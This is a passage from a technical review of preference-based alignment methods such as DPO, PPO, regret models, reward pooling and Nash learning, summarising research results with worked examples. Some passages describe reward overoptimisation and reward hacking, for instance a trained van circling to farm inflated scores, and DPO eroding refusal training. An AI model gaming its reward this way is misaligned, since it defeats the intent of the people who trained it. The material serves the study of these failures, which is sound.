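In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on DPO and two relatives with differently shaped losses, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, at seven values of β, and measured quality by GPT-4's preferences. Win rates again rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. When β was low, most runs peaked after a quarter of a single pass through the data. Gao's formula fitted these win rates too, with half the error of a simple quadratic in the KL divergence. The largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, while the smallest models began to decline almost at once.

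So removing the reward model does not prevent over-optimisation, though the cause is somewhat different. In reinforcement learning, the policy samples replies that the reward model overrates. DPO scores only the replies in its pairs, and its loss barely constrains the probability of any others. Suppose there are three possible replies, A, B and C, the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability minimises the loss, even one that gives each a tiny share and puts nearly everything on C, which nobody judged.

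The 2024 study also found that how accurately a model's implicit reward ranked pairs was almost unrelated to the quality of its summaries. He, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Ultra-DPO*, saw the same pattern within a single training run on Anthropic's dialogue data. DPO's accuracy on unseen pairs kept improving after its win rate against the reference policy had begun to fall. A developer who uses the loss or the accuracy to decide when to stop training may therefore stop much too late.

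He and colleagues also trained a policy with reinforcement learning on a learned reward, and its reward and win rate rose together for as long as they measured. While the policies were still close to the reference, DPO had the higher win rate at the same KL divergence. The comparison is useful because both methods used the same data, but the reinforcement-learning run may have ended before the decline that Gao's team observed. KL divergence is also an unreliable basis for comparing methods, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning reached a much higher KL divergence than choosing the best of several answers did for the same improvement.

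### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the chosen reply's change in log-probability and the rejected reply's. In the worked pair, the changes were +2 and −1. Changes of −2 and −5 would give the same margin of 0.3 and the same loss, although the chosen reply would be only 0.14 times as likely as before. In practice, the chosen reply often becomes less likely, and the lost probability has to go to other replies.

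Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*. It is harmless if the probability goes to replies that mean the same thing. To find out where it goes, they trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to lowercase "yes". When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

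A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with related meanings tend to have similar lists. An update towards "No" and away from "Never" moves the model's internal state along the difference between the two lists, so whatever they share cancels out. For a toy version, use two numbers, one for how strongly a word denies and one for how casual it is:

| Word | Numbers | Change in score |
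|---|---:|---:|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 |
| Never | (3, 0) | −3 |
| Yes | (−2, 1) | +3 |

"No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1), and the last column multiplies each word's numbers by these and adds the results. "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as the rater wanted, but "Yes" becomes more likely relative to both. In reinforcement learning, the policy would soon produce "Yes" during practice and a reasonable reward model would give it a low score, but DPO trained on fixed pairs has no such check.

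The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a standard test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop, and worked better than the more common remedy of adding a supervised term that keeps training the model on the chosen answer. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and found that the chosen answers largely kept their probability, but it didn't test the same setup without the term.

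The chosen answer's probability can fall while the model improves. The reference policy has usually learned to imitate the chosen answers, so almost any movement away from it makes them less likely on average. In the 2024 scaling study by Rafailov and colleagues, win rates at first rose as the chosen answers became less likely, and fell only later. A fall in probability is riskier on tasks where few answers are right. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning.

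The decline also tends to continue once it has begun. In one experiment, *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) found that 99.63% of the chosen answers that lost probability in the first pass through the data kept losing it in each of the next three. A modified loss, which pulls an answer back towards the reference more strongly as its probability falls, reduced that share to 4.21%.

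### DPO against reinforcement learning

The equivalence between DPO and the two-stage method requires comparisons that cover every reply, which no dataset has. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) proved that every policy the two-stage method can arrive at also minimises DPO's loss, but that DPO's loss is also minimised by policies the two-stage method can't arrive at. In their example, the reference policy gives replies A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C, and the only comparison prefers A to B. Any policy that never produces B minimises DPO's loss, including one that produces C 90% of the time. Reinforcement learning can't arrive at that policy because the KL penalty for producing C would be infinite.

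They then compared the methods in practice and tested an iterative form of DPO, in which the current model writes new answers, a reward model or a set of program tests labels them, and the cycle repeats.

| Test | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Safe answers (SafeRLHF) | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Introductory programming problems (APPS) | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
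| Competition problems (APPS) | 3.9% | – | 3.7% | 9.1% |
| Harder competition problems (CodeContests) | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on safety, but its answers were much less helpful. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better in 42% of comparisons and DPO's better in 30%, and rated the rest as ties. On CodeContests, the model trained with ordinary DPO produced a lot of meaningless code and solved none of the problems.

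The programming results are weak evidence about learned rewards, because PPO's reward there came from running the program against test cases, not from a reward model. Iterative DPO used the same kind of tests to label its pairs and still did worse than the supervised model it started from, so the problem seems to be learning from pairs, not poor feedback. The results also depended on model size. The table shows programming results for a model with 34 billion parameters. With seven billion, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the supervised model's 30.0%.

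PPO also needed careful tuning. With basic PPO, the large model solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half as many as before training. Rescaling the training signal, using much larger batches and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised this to 44.4%. A team that tested only the basic version would have reported that reinforcement learning made the model worse. Weak versions of PPO may explain some of the early results in which DPO did better.

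Lambert, reviewing this and other comparisons, concludes that reinforcement learning generally does better, but that DPO is only "a hair behind" and the choice of data matters far more than the choice of algorithm. That seems right for chat but too generous to DPO for code. It isn't obvious why a reward model should help at all when it learns from the same comparisons as DPO. Unlike standard DPO, reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own current answers, and the results for iterative DPO suggest that this accounts for part of the gap on safety.

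He and colleagues try to get this benefit without a reward model. Their method, Ultra-DPO, adds a term to DPO's loss in which the policy writes new answers and scores them with its own implicit reward. They report better results than DPO, PPO and several other methods of both kinds. The extra term contains no new information about what people want. Its gradient is the gradient of the KL divergence from the reference policy multiplied by the difference between two settings, so the term either pushes the policy further from the reference or holds it back, depending on which setting is larger. If it helps, it does so by controlling how the policy behaves on answers outside the dataset, where plain DPO is weakest.

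### Why an implicit reward can be a worse judge

A policy trained with DPO can also be used to score answers, as the DPO paper's subtitle suggests by calling a language model "secretly a reward model", but it tends to score them badly. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, a model trained with DPO averaged 55.4%, while four explicit reward models scored between 62% and 70%. The models had different training data, so this comparison can't isolate the cause of the gap.

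Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared explicit and implicit reward models fairly by training both on the same data, from the same language model and with the same loss. The explicit model uses one extra layer to turn the language model's internal representation of the whole answer into a score. The implicit model scores the answer by the log-probability of its tokens, relative to the reference policy.

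Judging answers with an implicit reward evidently doesn't require the ability to write them. This counts against a popular explanation for the gap, which is that the implicit model has a harder job because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The team tested the explanation on the puzzle of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start, where a solution is much easier to check than to find. The implicit model told correct routes from incorrect ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the explicit model's 98.0%, yet it never produced a correct route. To score a correct answer above an incorrect one, the policy only has to make the correct one more likely, relative to the incorrect one, than it was before. The correct answer's probability could rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion, and the policy would still,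 in practice, never write it.

Their explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. They trained an implicit and an explicit reward model to prefer a few hand-written replies that agreed with a statement over a few that disagreed with it. Both learned this perfectly, but when the replies were paraphrased, the explicit model still got every pair right, while the implicit one got about 2% right, far worse than guessing. Raising the probability of particular words had lowered the probability of other words with the same meaning. An explicit reward avoids this because sentences with similar meanings have similar internal representations.

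With six ordinary language models and a large set of general preference data, the differences were smaller:

| Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Same answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |

In the last row, the implicit reward did better on unfamiliar subjects, so a learned reward does not always generalise better. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for future work. When they trained on mathematics instead, both kinds of reward scored close to chance on unfamiliar subjects, but on reworded mathematics the explicit reward scored 98.8% and the implicit one 51.5%.

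These figures measure how well a model ranks answers, not how well it writes them. The team suggests that sensitivity to wording may also explain why DPO's policies fall behind those trained with reinforcement learning. That is plausible, but the scaling study found hardly any connection between the accuracy of an implicit reward and the quality of the policy's writing, so a model that ranks answers poorly may still write decent ones.

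A separate reward model is also easier to examine. Interconnects' *Why reward models are key for alignment*, from early 2024, points out that anyone can give one a made-up pair of texts, for instance to test for bias, and compare the scores. When Nathan Lambert fed a reward model a sentence piece by piece, it scored "I love to" at 2.17, "I love to walk" at −0.39 and "I love to walk the dog" at 2.31, for no clear reason. The same check on a model trained with DPO also requires the reference policy, and developers often don't publish which one they used.

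## Preferences as judgements of regret: a misreading that the reward step can hide

A chatbot's reply is usually complete when a rater judges it, but a short clip of a robot or a car usually stops partway through the task, so a sensible rater also considers the state the robot or car ends up in. Since Christiano and colleagues' work in 2017, most systems that learn from clips have assumed that people compare only the *partial return*, the total reward collected within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead compare *regret*, meaning how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour.

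### Two clips with the same reward

Suppose a delivery van is six blocks from its destination, each block of driving costs $1, and arriving earns $50. The van drives two blocks towards the destination in clip A and two blocks away from it in clip B. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one, but nearly everyone would pick A.

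When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret}=V^*(s_{\text{start}})-\Big(\sum_t r_t+V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big)$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the reward still to come if the van does as well as possible from position $s$. The starting point is worth 50 − 6 = 44. Clip A costs 2 and ends at a point worth 46, so its regret is 0. Clip B costs 2 and ends at a point worth 42, so its regret is 4. The regret model puts this difference into the usual logistic function and predicts that people pick A 98% of the time.

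The two models can also rank clips in opposite orders. One clip might end with a car speeding towards a wall, while another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. Partial return favours the speeding car because its clip ends before any penalty, whereas regret favours the scraped car.

When luck plays a part, regret measures the decision rather than its outcome, so buying a lottery ticket is a mistake even in a clip where the ticket wins. The general formula uses each action's *advantage*, $A^*(s,a)$, which is the expected total reward after taking that action minus the expected total after taking the best one. The best action has an advantage of 0, and worse actions have negative advantages. A clip's regret is minus the sum of its actions' advantages. For the van, driving a block towards the destination has an advantage of 0, and driving a block away has an advantage of −2, because it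 costs $1 and makes the remaining journey a block longer.

If two clips start in the same place, run to the end of the task and involve no luck, the models predict the same preferences. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated raters to compare whole runs, partly to avoid generating labels that real people wouldn't give.

### What people chose

Knox and colleagues recruited people online, taught them a delivery game with rewards in dollars, and had them compare 40 to 50 pairs of clips each. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to favour the clip that improved the van's position more.

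The regret model predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50% for the option the person picked, so neither model predicts individual choices well. The team had deliberately made the best route hard to see from most positions, which put the regret model at a disadvantage. They had also collected some of the pairs solely to help the partial-return model. Without those pairs, that model produced policies worse than random driving.

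The choice of model mattered most when data was scarce. With about 180 preferences or more, rewards learned under either model always led to near-optimal driving. With 18 to 90 preferences, rewards learned under the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often.

Knox and colleagues proved that, in three situations, even unlimited comparisons by partial return can leave the right behaviour undetermined. In one, raters never make mistakes. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble has even odds of losing 10 or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. Someone who compares outcomes ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so their choices don't show whether to gamble. Random errors would help here, because people make fewer of them when the gap between returns is large.

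The proof also covers tasks that can vary in length. If the van earned $1 per block instead of paying $1, the totals of both two-block clips would rise by $4, so the predicted choice would not change, but the van would do best by never arriving. The last situation is clips of a single action, which contain no information about how much the rater discounts the future.

Regret avoids all three problems. Clips of optimal behaviour have zero regret and all other clips have more, so if people compare every possible pair often enough, the optimal clips rank highest. The actions in those clips are exactly those an optimal policy may take. Any reward function that fits the choices under the regret model must therefore have the right optimal policies. The proof assumes that people choose by regret, and no real dataset covers every pair.

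### Mistaking advantage for reward

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, offer an explanation for why reward models based on partial return have worked so well, even if partial return describes people poorly. Fitting a reward model means finding a number for each action so that the totals predict people's choices. If people choose by regret, those numbers are the advantages. What the developer calls a reward model is then an approximation of the optimal advantage function, which already shows which action is best. The van could simply take the highest-scoring action at every junction.

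If the developer still runs reinforcement learning, using a perfectly learned advantage function as the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, because the best possible total is 0 and only optimal actions achieve it. Training also gets easier, because each action's score already includes its long-term consequences. In simulated grid worlds, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned faster from the estimated advantages than from the true reward. Taking the highest-scoring action directly did better still, so the extra training was unnecessary. The two-stage method can therefore perform well even when it assumes the wrong model of how raters form preferences.

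The harm comes from errors in the estimate, especially a constant added to every score, which comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal. Suppose the fitted scores are all 1.5 too high, so that a block towards the destination scores 1.5 and a block away scores −0.5. The highest-scoring action is still to head for the destination. But a van trained to maximise the total can drive one block back and one forward, gain 1 on each round trip, and never arrive. If the scores are too low, training favours any way of ending the task, which is a problem in tasks that should continue indefinitely. Across 1,080 runs, whether the best loop had a positive or negative total was highly predictive of which approach did better.

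Knox and colleagues reduce this error by extending clips past the end of the task with dummy steps that give no reward. This brings the best score in each situation closer to 0 and greatly improves performance, but some arbitrary bias for or against finishing remains.

The mistake also weakens the argument that developers can reuse and inspect learned rewards. A true reward still holds when a route is blocked, but the advantage of turning towards a bridge is right only while the bridge is open. A developer inspecting the scores would see a 0 beside every correct turn and couldn't tell from them where the parcel was going.

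In chat, developers usually train a model to maximise the score of its next reply and ignore later turns. This is odd if the score is a reward, since the conversation continues, but correct if the score is an advantage, which already accounts for later turns. The algorithm is the same under both interpretations. The second fits the practice better, but it requires raters to consider how the rest of the conversation will go. The experiments tested only simulated grid worlds.

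### Direct methods for control

Removing the reward model doesn't in itself correct the misreading. Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, remove it but still assume that people compare partial returns. Like IQ-Learn, their method (IPL) learns a function $Q(s,a)$ and derives an implicit reward, $r_Q$, from it. Training adjusts $Q$ so that these rewards predict people's choices. For a preferred clip $c^+$ and a rejected clip $c^-$, the loss is

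$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_{c^+}r_Q-\sum_{c^-}r_Q\Big)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_Q^2\big]$$

The last term keeps the implicit rewards near zero. Without it, they can all rise together and $Q$ grows without limit, because only differences between them affect the predictions. Removing the term cut the score on one simulated hopping task from 73.6 to 10.4. IPL is only partly direct, because it still learns value functions by reinforcement learning and then derives a policy from them.

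Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from regret and remove the value functions too. If the policy gets a bonus for randomness, weighted by α, the best policy takes each action with probability $e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$. The advantage is therefore α times the logarithm of the policy's own probability. Substituting this into the regret model gives a supervised loss on the policy:

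$$-\log\sigma\Big(\alpha\sum_{c^+}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)-\alpha\sum_{c^-}\gamma^t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)$$

Suppose the current policy gives the two actions in the preferred clip probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, and those in the rejected clip 0.2 and 0.3. With α and γ both 1, multiplying the probabilities within each clip gives 0.30 and 0.06, a ratio of 5 to 1. The modelled probability that the rater prefers the first clip is therefore 5/6, and the loss is 0.18. Training raises the first product relative to the second. DPO is the one-step counterpart of this method for language models.

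With unlimited preferences that follow the regret model, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) recovers the optimal policy. With limited data, its loss, like DPO's, allows the policy to favour actions that appear in no clip. To counter this, Hejna and colleagues multiply the rejected clip's sum of log-probabilities by a number below 1. Raising both clips' log-probabilities by the same amount then lowers the loss, so training favours policies that stay close to recorded behaviour.

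The CPL paper tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using 2,500 attempts per task by policies that succeeded about half the time. A program labelled 64-step clips by regret. When the policy received the positions of the arm and objects, CPL beat a two-stage method on five of the six tasks. When the policy worked from images and there were few comparisons per clip, the two methods performed about equally well on most tasks. The image version of CPL had 2.1 million parameters and trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 9.6 million and 16.5 hours for the two-stage method. The labels were designed to match CPL's assumption, though according to the argument about advantages, they should also have suited the two-stage method.

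Both direct methods were also tried on the same sets of 100 or 500 real human preferences about simulated walking and hopping. Each paper ran its own version of the two-stage method, and a score of 100 is roughly expert level:

| Task and recorded behaviour | Two-stage, IPL paper | IPL | Two-stage, CPL paper | CPL |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper, including expert runs | 103.0 | 74.5 | 88.6 | 109.1 |
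| Hopper, practice runs | 70.2 | 73.6 | 60.2 | 72.4 |
| Walker, including expert runs | 109.1 | 108.5 | 99.9 | 109.2 |
| Walker, practice runs | 68.8 | 59.9 | 71.6 | 48.3 |

The two-stage scores differ by up to 14 points between the papers, so a lead of that size is weak evidence that one method is better. Hejna and Sadigh describe IPL as equal to or better than the two-stage method on six of eight tasks, but they count scores within 5% as equal. Across all eight tasks, the two-stage method averaged 83.7 and IPL 79.2. IPL's results varied less between runs, and it had 20% fewer parameters.

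CPL did badly on the walker's practice runs. Hejna and colleagues suspect this was because a single person had labelled the runs by a rule planned in advance, which may not follow regret. CPL also needed more comparisons than the human data contained, so the team trained a separate network to predict which clip the person would prefer and used it to label many more pairs. That network is a learned substitute for the rater, though it isn't a reward model in the usual sense because it judges whole clips rather than single actions.

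Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, replaced the human rater with Google's Gemini. They gave it three frames from each clip and a description of the task, asked which clip did the task better, and trained a policy on the answers with CPL's loss. Gemini was wrong in 20% to 30% of comparisons. The policy still succeeded 70.0% of the time on average across four simulated tasks, compared with 61.7% using a reward model trained on the same answers and 78.3% using CPL with correct labels. It also did best on a real robot arm that picked up a banana and opened a drawer, though with only ten trials per task.

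Luu and colleagues tuned their own method for each task and suggest that the reward model needed more tuning, which may explain some of the gap. The direct method trained in 0.4 hours instead of 1.3, with a fifth of the parameters. But collecting 10,000 answers from Gemini took about ten hours for either method, so the total time fell by less than a tenth.

### The best behaviour for whom?

To judge regret, a rater must know what the best behaviour would be. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff and the other a longer road inland. For a perfect driver the cliff road is better. But the trained car may not drive perfectly, and a rater who assumes it will may teach it to take a road it can't handle.

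One theory replaces the best possible policy in the regret formula with the policy the rater believes the system will end up with. In a study with human participants, priming people about the system's abilities changed their preferences significantly. In simulations, training often went better when raters did not assume perfect behaviour. Under this theory, raters would ideally have an accurate belief about the system's policy after training, but they can hardly know that policy during training.

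*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) makes a less demanding assumption, that raters add the reward within a clip to what they expect the current policy to earn afterwards. This requires them only to extrapolate from what they are watching. SP3O trains a policy on such comparisons without a reward model or value function. It asks several raters about each pair, which takes more human labour, and converts the share who agree into a difference in value. The paper reports that SP3O beat three other methods that do not use reward models in most tests on simulated robots and a language model.

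### Changing the raters to fit the formula

Developers can also change how people answer instead of changing the algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried this with a version of the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. When they displayed each clip's partial return or regret beside it, people's choices followed the displayed quantity significantly more closely. This is only a proof of concept, because a developer who could calculate these numbers would already know the reward.

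Training people to work out one of the quantities themselves also had a strong effect. Each group had ten people. When participants moved to a new game with different rewards, training in partial return still affected their choices, but training in regret did not. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect fatigue. Regret training also had less room to improve results, because the untrained group already followed regret more closely than the trained group followed partial return.

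The easiest change was to reword the question. Compared with the neutral "Which path do you prefer?", asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift in answers towards partial return. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" produced no significant shift towards regret. In a game with random tunnels, however, a question intended to make people consider both the reward in the clip and where it left the van did shift answers significantly towards regret. With nine or ten people per group, these results are tentative.

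Closer agreement with the formula usually led to better learned rewards, but not always. People trained in partial return gave answers that fitted the partial-return model much better, yet the rewards learned from those answers performed worse than the untrained group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the model's identifiability problems. Teaching people to ignore where a clip leaves the van removes information that their answers would otherwise have contained.

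Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that these methods change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward. That is plausible in their experiments, where everyone had learned the same scoring rule. It is less clear when people have their own wishes. A passenger who gets carsick may prefer the slow road but, when asked which route reflects better decision-making, may pick the fast one, as a good driver would. That answer fits the regret formula better, but it is a less accurate record of what the passenger wants.

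Rewording a question to match the algorithm seems reasonable when the new question is still about what the rater wants. Teaching people to calculate regret mostly gives them work that the algorithm was supposed to do, and the participants' fatigue suggests that it doesn't scale. For control tasks, changing the algorithm seems better, since untrained people already lean towards regret and CPL can learn from such answers directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting separate sets of answers to different questions. In a lottery, answers based on partial return show that winning is better than losing, while answers based on regret show that buying the ticket was unwise. A system given the question behind each answer could learn both.

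## When people disagree: what one reward does to pooled preferences

Even when all raters understand the question in the same way, they may want different answers. Suppose the assistant can reply to the question about the lease in three ways. Reply A is the bare answer, reply B adds two sentences of explanation, and reply C runs to five paragraphs. Of the raters, 60% want brevity and rank A over B over C. The other 40% want to understand the clause and rank B over C over A. The developer collects equally many comparisons of each pair, and every rater picks the reply they rank higher:

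| Reply | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

The last column gives the Bradley-Terry rewards that best fit these choices, with C's reward set to zero. B has the highest reward, and the fitted model predicts that A beats B only 42% of the time, although 60% of raters chose A over B. Training then magnifies the small gap between the two rewards. If the reference policy gives the three replies equal probability and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy writes B about 95% of the time.

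There is a good case for A, because it wins every head-to-head vote. The case for B is that nobody ranks it last, whereas 40% of raters rank A last. To know which reply does more good on average, the developer would have to know how much people care, which the comparisons don't show. B is better if the first group barely minds two extra sentences and the second can't act on a bare answer, but A is better if the first group has no time to read past one line and the second is only curious.

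### The voting rule inside the reward model

Ranking options by their average win rate is a voting rule called the *Borda count*. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that ordinary preference learning always ranks replies this way when the model can give each reply any reward and has enough data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. At the best fit, each reply's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. For A, the predictions are 42% against B and 78% against C, which average 60%. Raising a reply's reward raises its predicted win rate against every rival, so replies with higher average win rates must get higher rewards.

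The Borda count favours widely acceptable replies, which can be an advantage in a product that serves everybody. Halpern and colleagues also report the classic complaint that it rewards bland options over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

The result also depends on which replies the developer compares. Suppose the developer draws both replies in each comparison at random from a pool. A comes first if C makes up less than a fifth of the pool, and B comes first if C makes up more. A language model that keeps producing reworded versions of the five-paragraph reply can therefore change whether A or B comes first, although no rater has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies with many near-duplicates, but the developer then has to decide how similar two replies must be to count as duplicates.

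Data cleaning can also change how preferences are pooled. According to the same survey, many prominent projects have several people judge a pair and keep only the majority's choice. This replaces the Borda count with the *Copeland rule*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win, though an engineer could regard it as removing noise. In the example, A would beat both B and C in the cleaned data, and B would beat C, so the fitted reward would put A first.

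Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters also have an incentive to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who want brevity falsely said they preferred C to B, the average win rates would be 60% for A, 40% for B and 50% for C, and they would get A, their first choice.

### Hidden context

The proof covers more than disagreement between people. It applies to any *hidden context*, Siththaranjan and colleagues' term for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, which instructions they were following, or a lapse of attention. In their main example, a chatbot helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but may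 leave poorer students without the information they need to afford college.

Hidden context is harmless if it affects every reply in the same random way, because the learned reward then ranks the replies by their average usefulness. But Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no algorithm can recover that ranking in general from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Averaging people's numerical ratings would recover it if the ratings were honest and on a common scale. The researchers caution that even then, giving full weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

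Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, gives each reply a range of possible rewards instead of a single one. One version learns a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each reply, and predicts that reply $a$ beats reply $b$ with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2+s_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 0.9 and both standard deviations are 0.5, the prediction is 90%. If one standard deviation is 2, it falls to 67%. The other version, called categorical, divides the scale into fixed levels and learns a probability for each, so it can represent a reply that half the raters love and half hate. A wide spread warns the developer that something unrecorded is affecting people's judgements, and more data of the same kind won't remove it.

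They tested the method on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Merging the two sets hides which standard each rater applied. For each jailbreak, a prompt written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply, the reward model scored a safe reply and a harmful one. The cautious versions in the table score a reply by the first percentile of its distribution, roughly the worst plausible judgement of it.

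| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful reply | Identifies the more helpful reply |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

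The cautious categorical model failed just over half as often as the standard model trained on both sets, but scored two points lower at judging helpfulness. The improvement came from the caution, since without it both distributional models did worse than the standard one. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored existing replies and did not train a chatbot on these rewards, so the effect on an actual assistant is uncertain.

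Caution suits jailbreaks because a reply that is very good by one standard and very bad by the other is usually one to avoid. It is less clearly right for the lease, where it would count against A simply because 40% of raters dislike it. It would not reliably help with the Pell Grant either, because the comparisons don't record how much more the information matters to the students who need it. Comparisons also don't fully determine the distributions, since doubling every mean and every standard deviation in the formula above leaves all the predictions unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses this problem by adding coarse labels of each reply's quality.

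### Optimising the preferences themselves

A developer can also avoid giving replies scores at all. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a *preference model*, which takes two replies and predicts how likely a random person is to prefer one to the other. They then look for a policy that does well against every rival:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\Pr(\pi\succ\pi')$$

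Here $\Pr(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers a reply from π to one from π′. This is a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to produce the preferred reply. The solution is a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither player can do better by changing only their own policy. No rival policy can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that, with no KL penalty, this policy is the one chosen by a voting rule called the *maximal lottery*.

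In the lease example, the equilibrium is to write A every time, since A beats both alternatives. The method therefore reverses the fitted reward's choice, but it doesn't represent the minority any better, because 40% of people now always get the reply they like least. If the first group shrank from 60% to 49%, B would beat both alternatives and the equilibrium would switch to writing B every time. The fitted reward has a similar threshold, putting A first once the first group exceeds two-thirds.

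The Nash policy mixes replies when the majority's preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people and three replies, where each type has a firm preference within one pair of replies and is indifferent about the other pairs. Pooling their preferences gives a majority for reply 2 over reply 1, reply 1 over reply 3, and reply 3 over reply 2. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a fitted reward puts reply 1 slightly ahead, and a policy trained to maximise that reward always produces reply 1. The Nash policy produces replies 1 and 2 with probability 0.35 each and reply 3 with probability 0.30. A small change in the population shifts these probabilities slightly but can switch the reward-maximising policy from one reply to another.

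Cycles may be common. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under its model of how rankings vary between raters, the chance that some reply beats all others tends to zero as the number of replies grows. But this result may have little bearing on the choice between a few clearly different answers, since most possible replies to a prompt are close variants of each other.

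#### Self-play

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, find the same kind of equilibrium with a single policy that plays against itself. The policy makes several attempts, a person or a model compares them, and each attempt's reward is the share of the others that it beats. The policy is then trained on these rewards with ordinary reinforcement learning. One player is enough because the game is symmetric, so two players that started with the same policy and learned the same way would stay identical.

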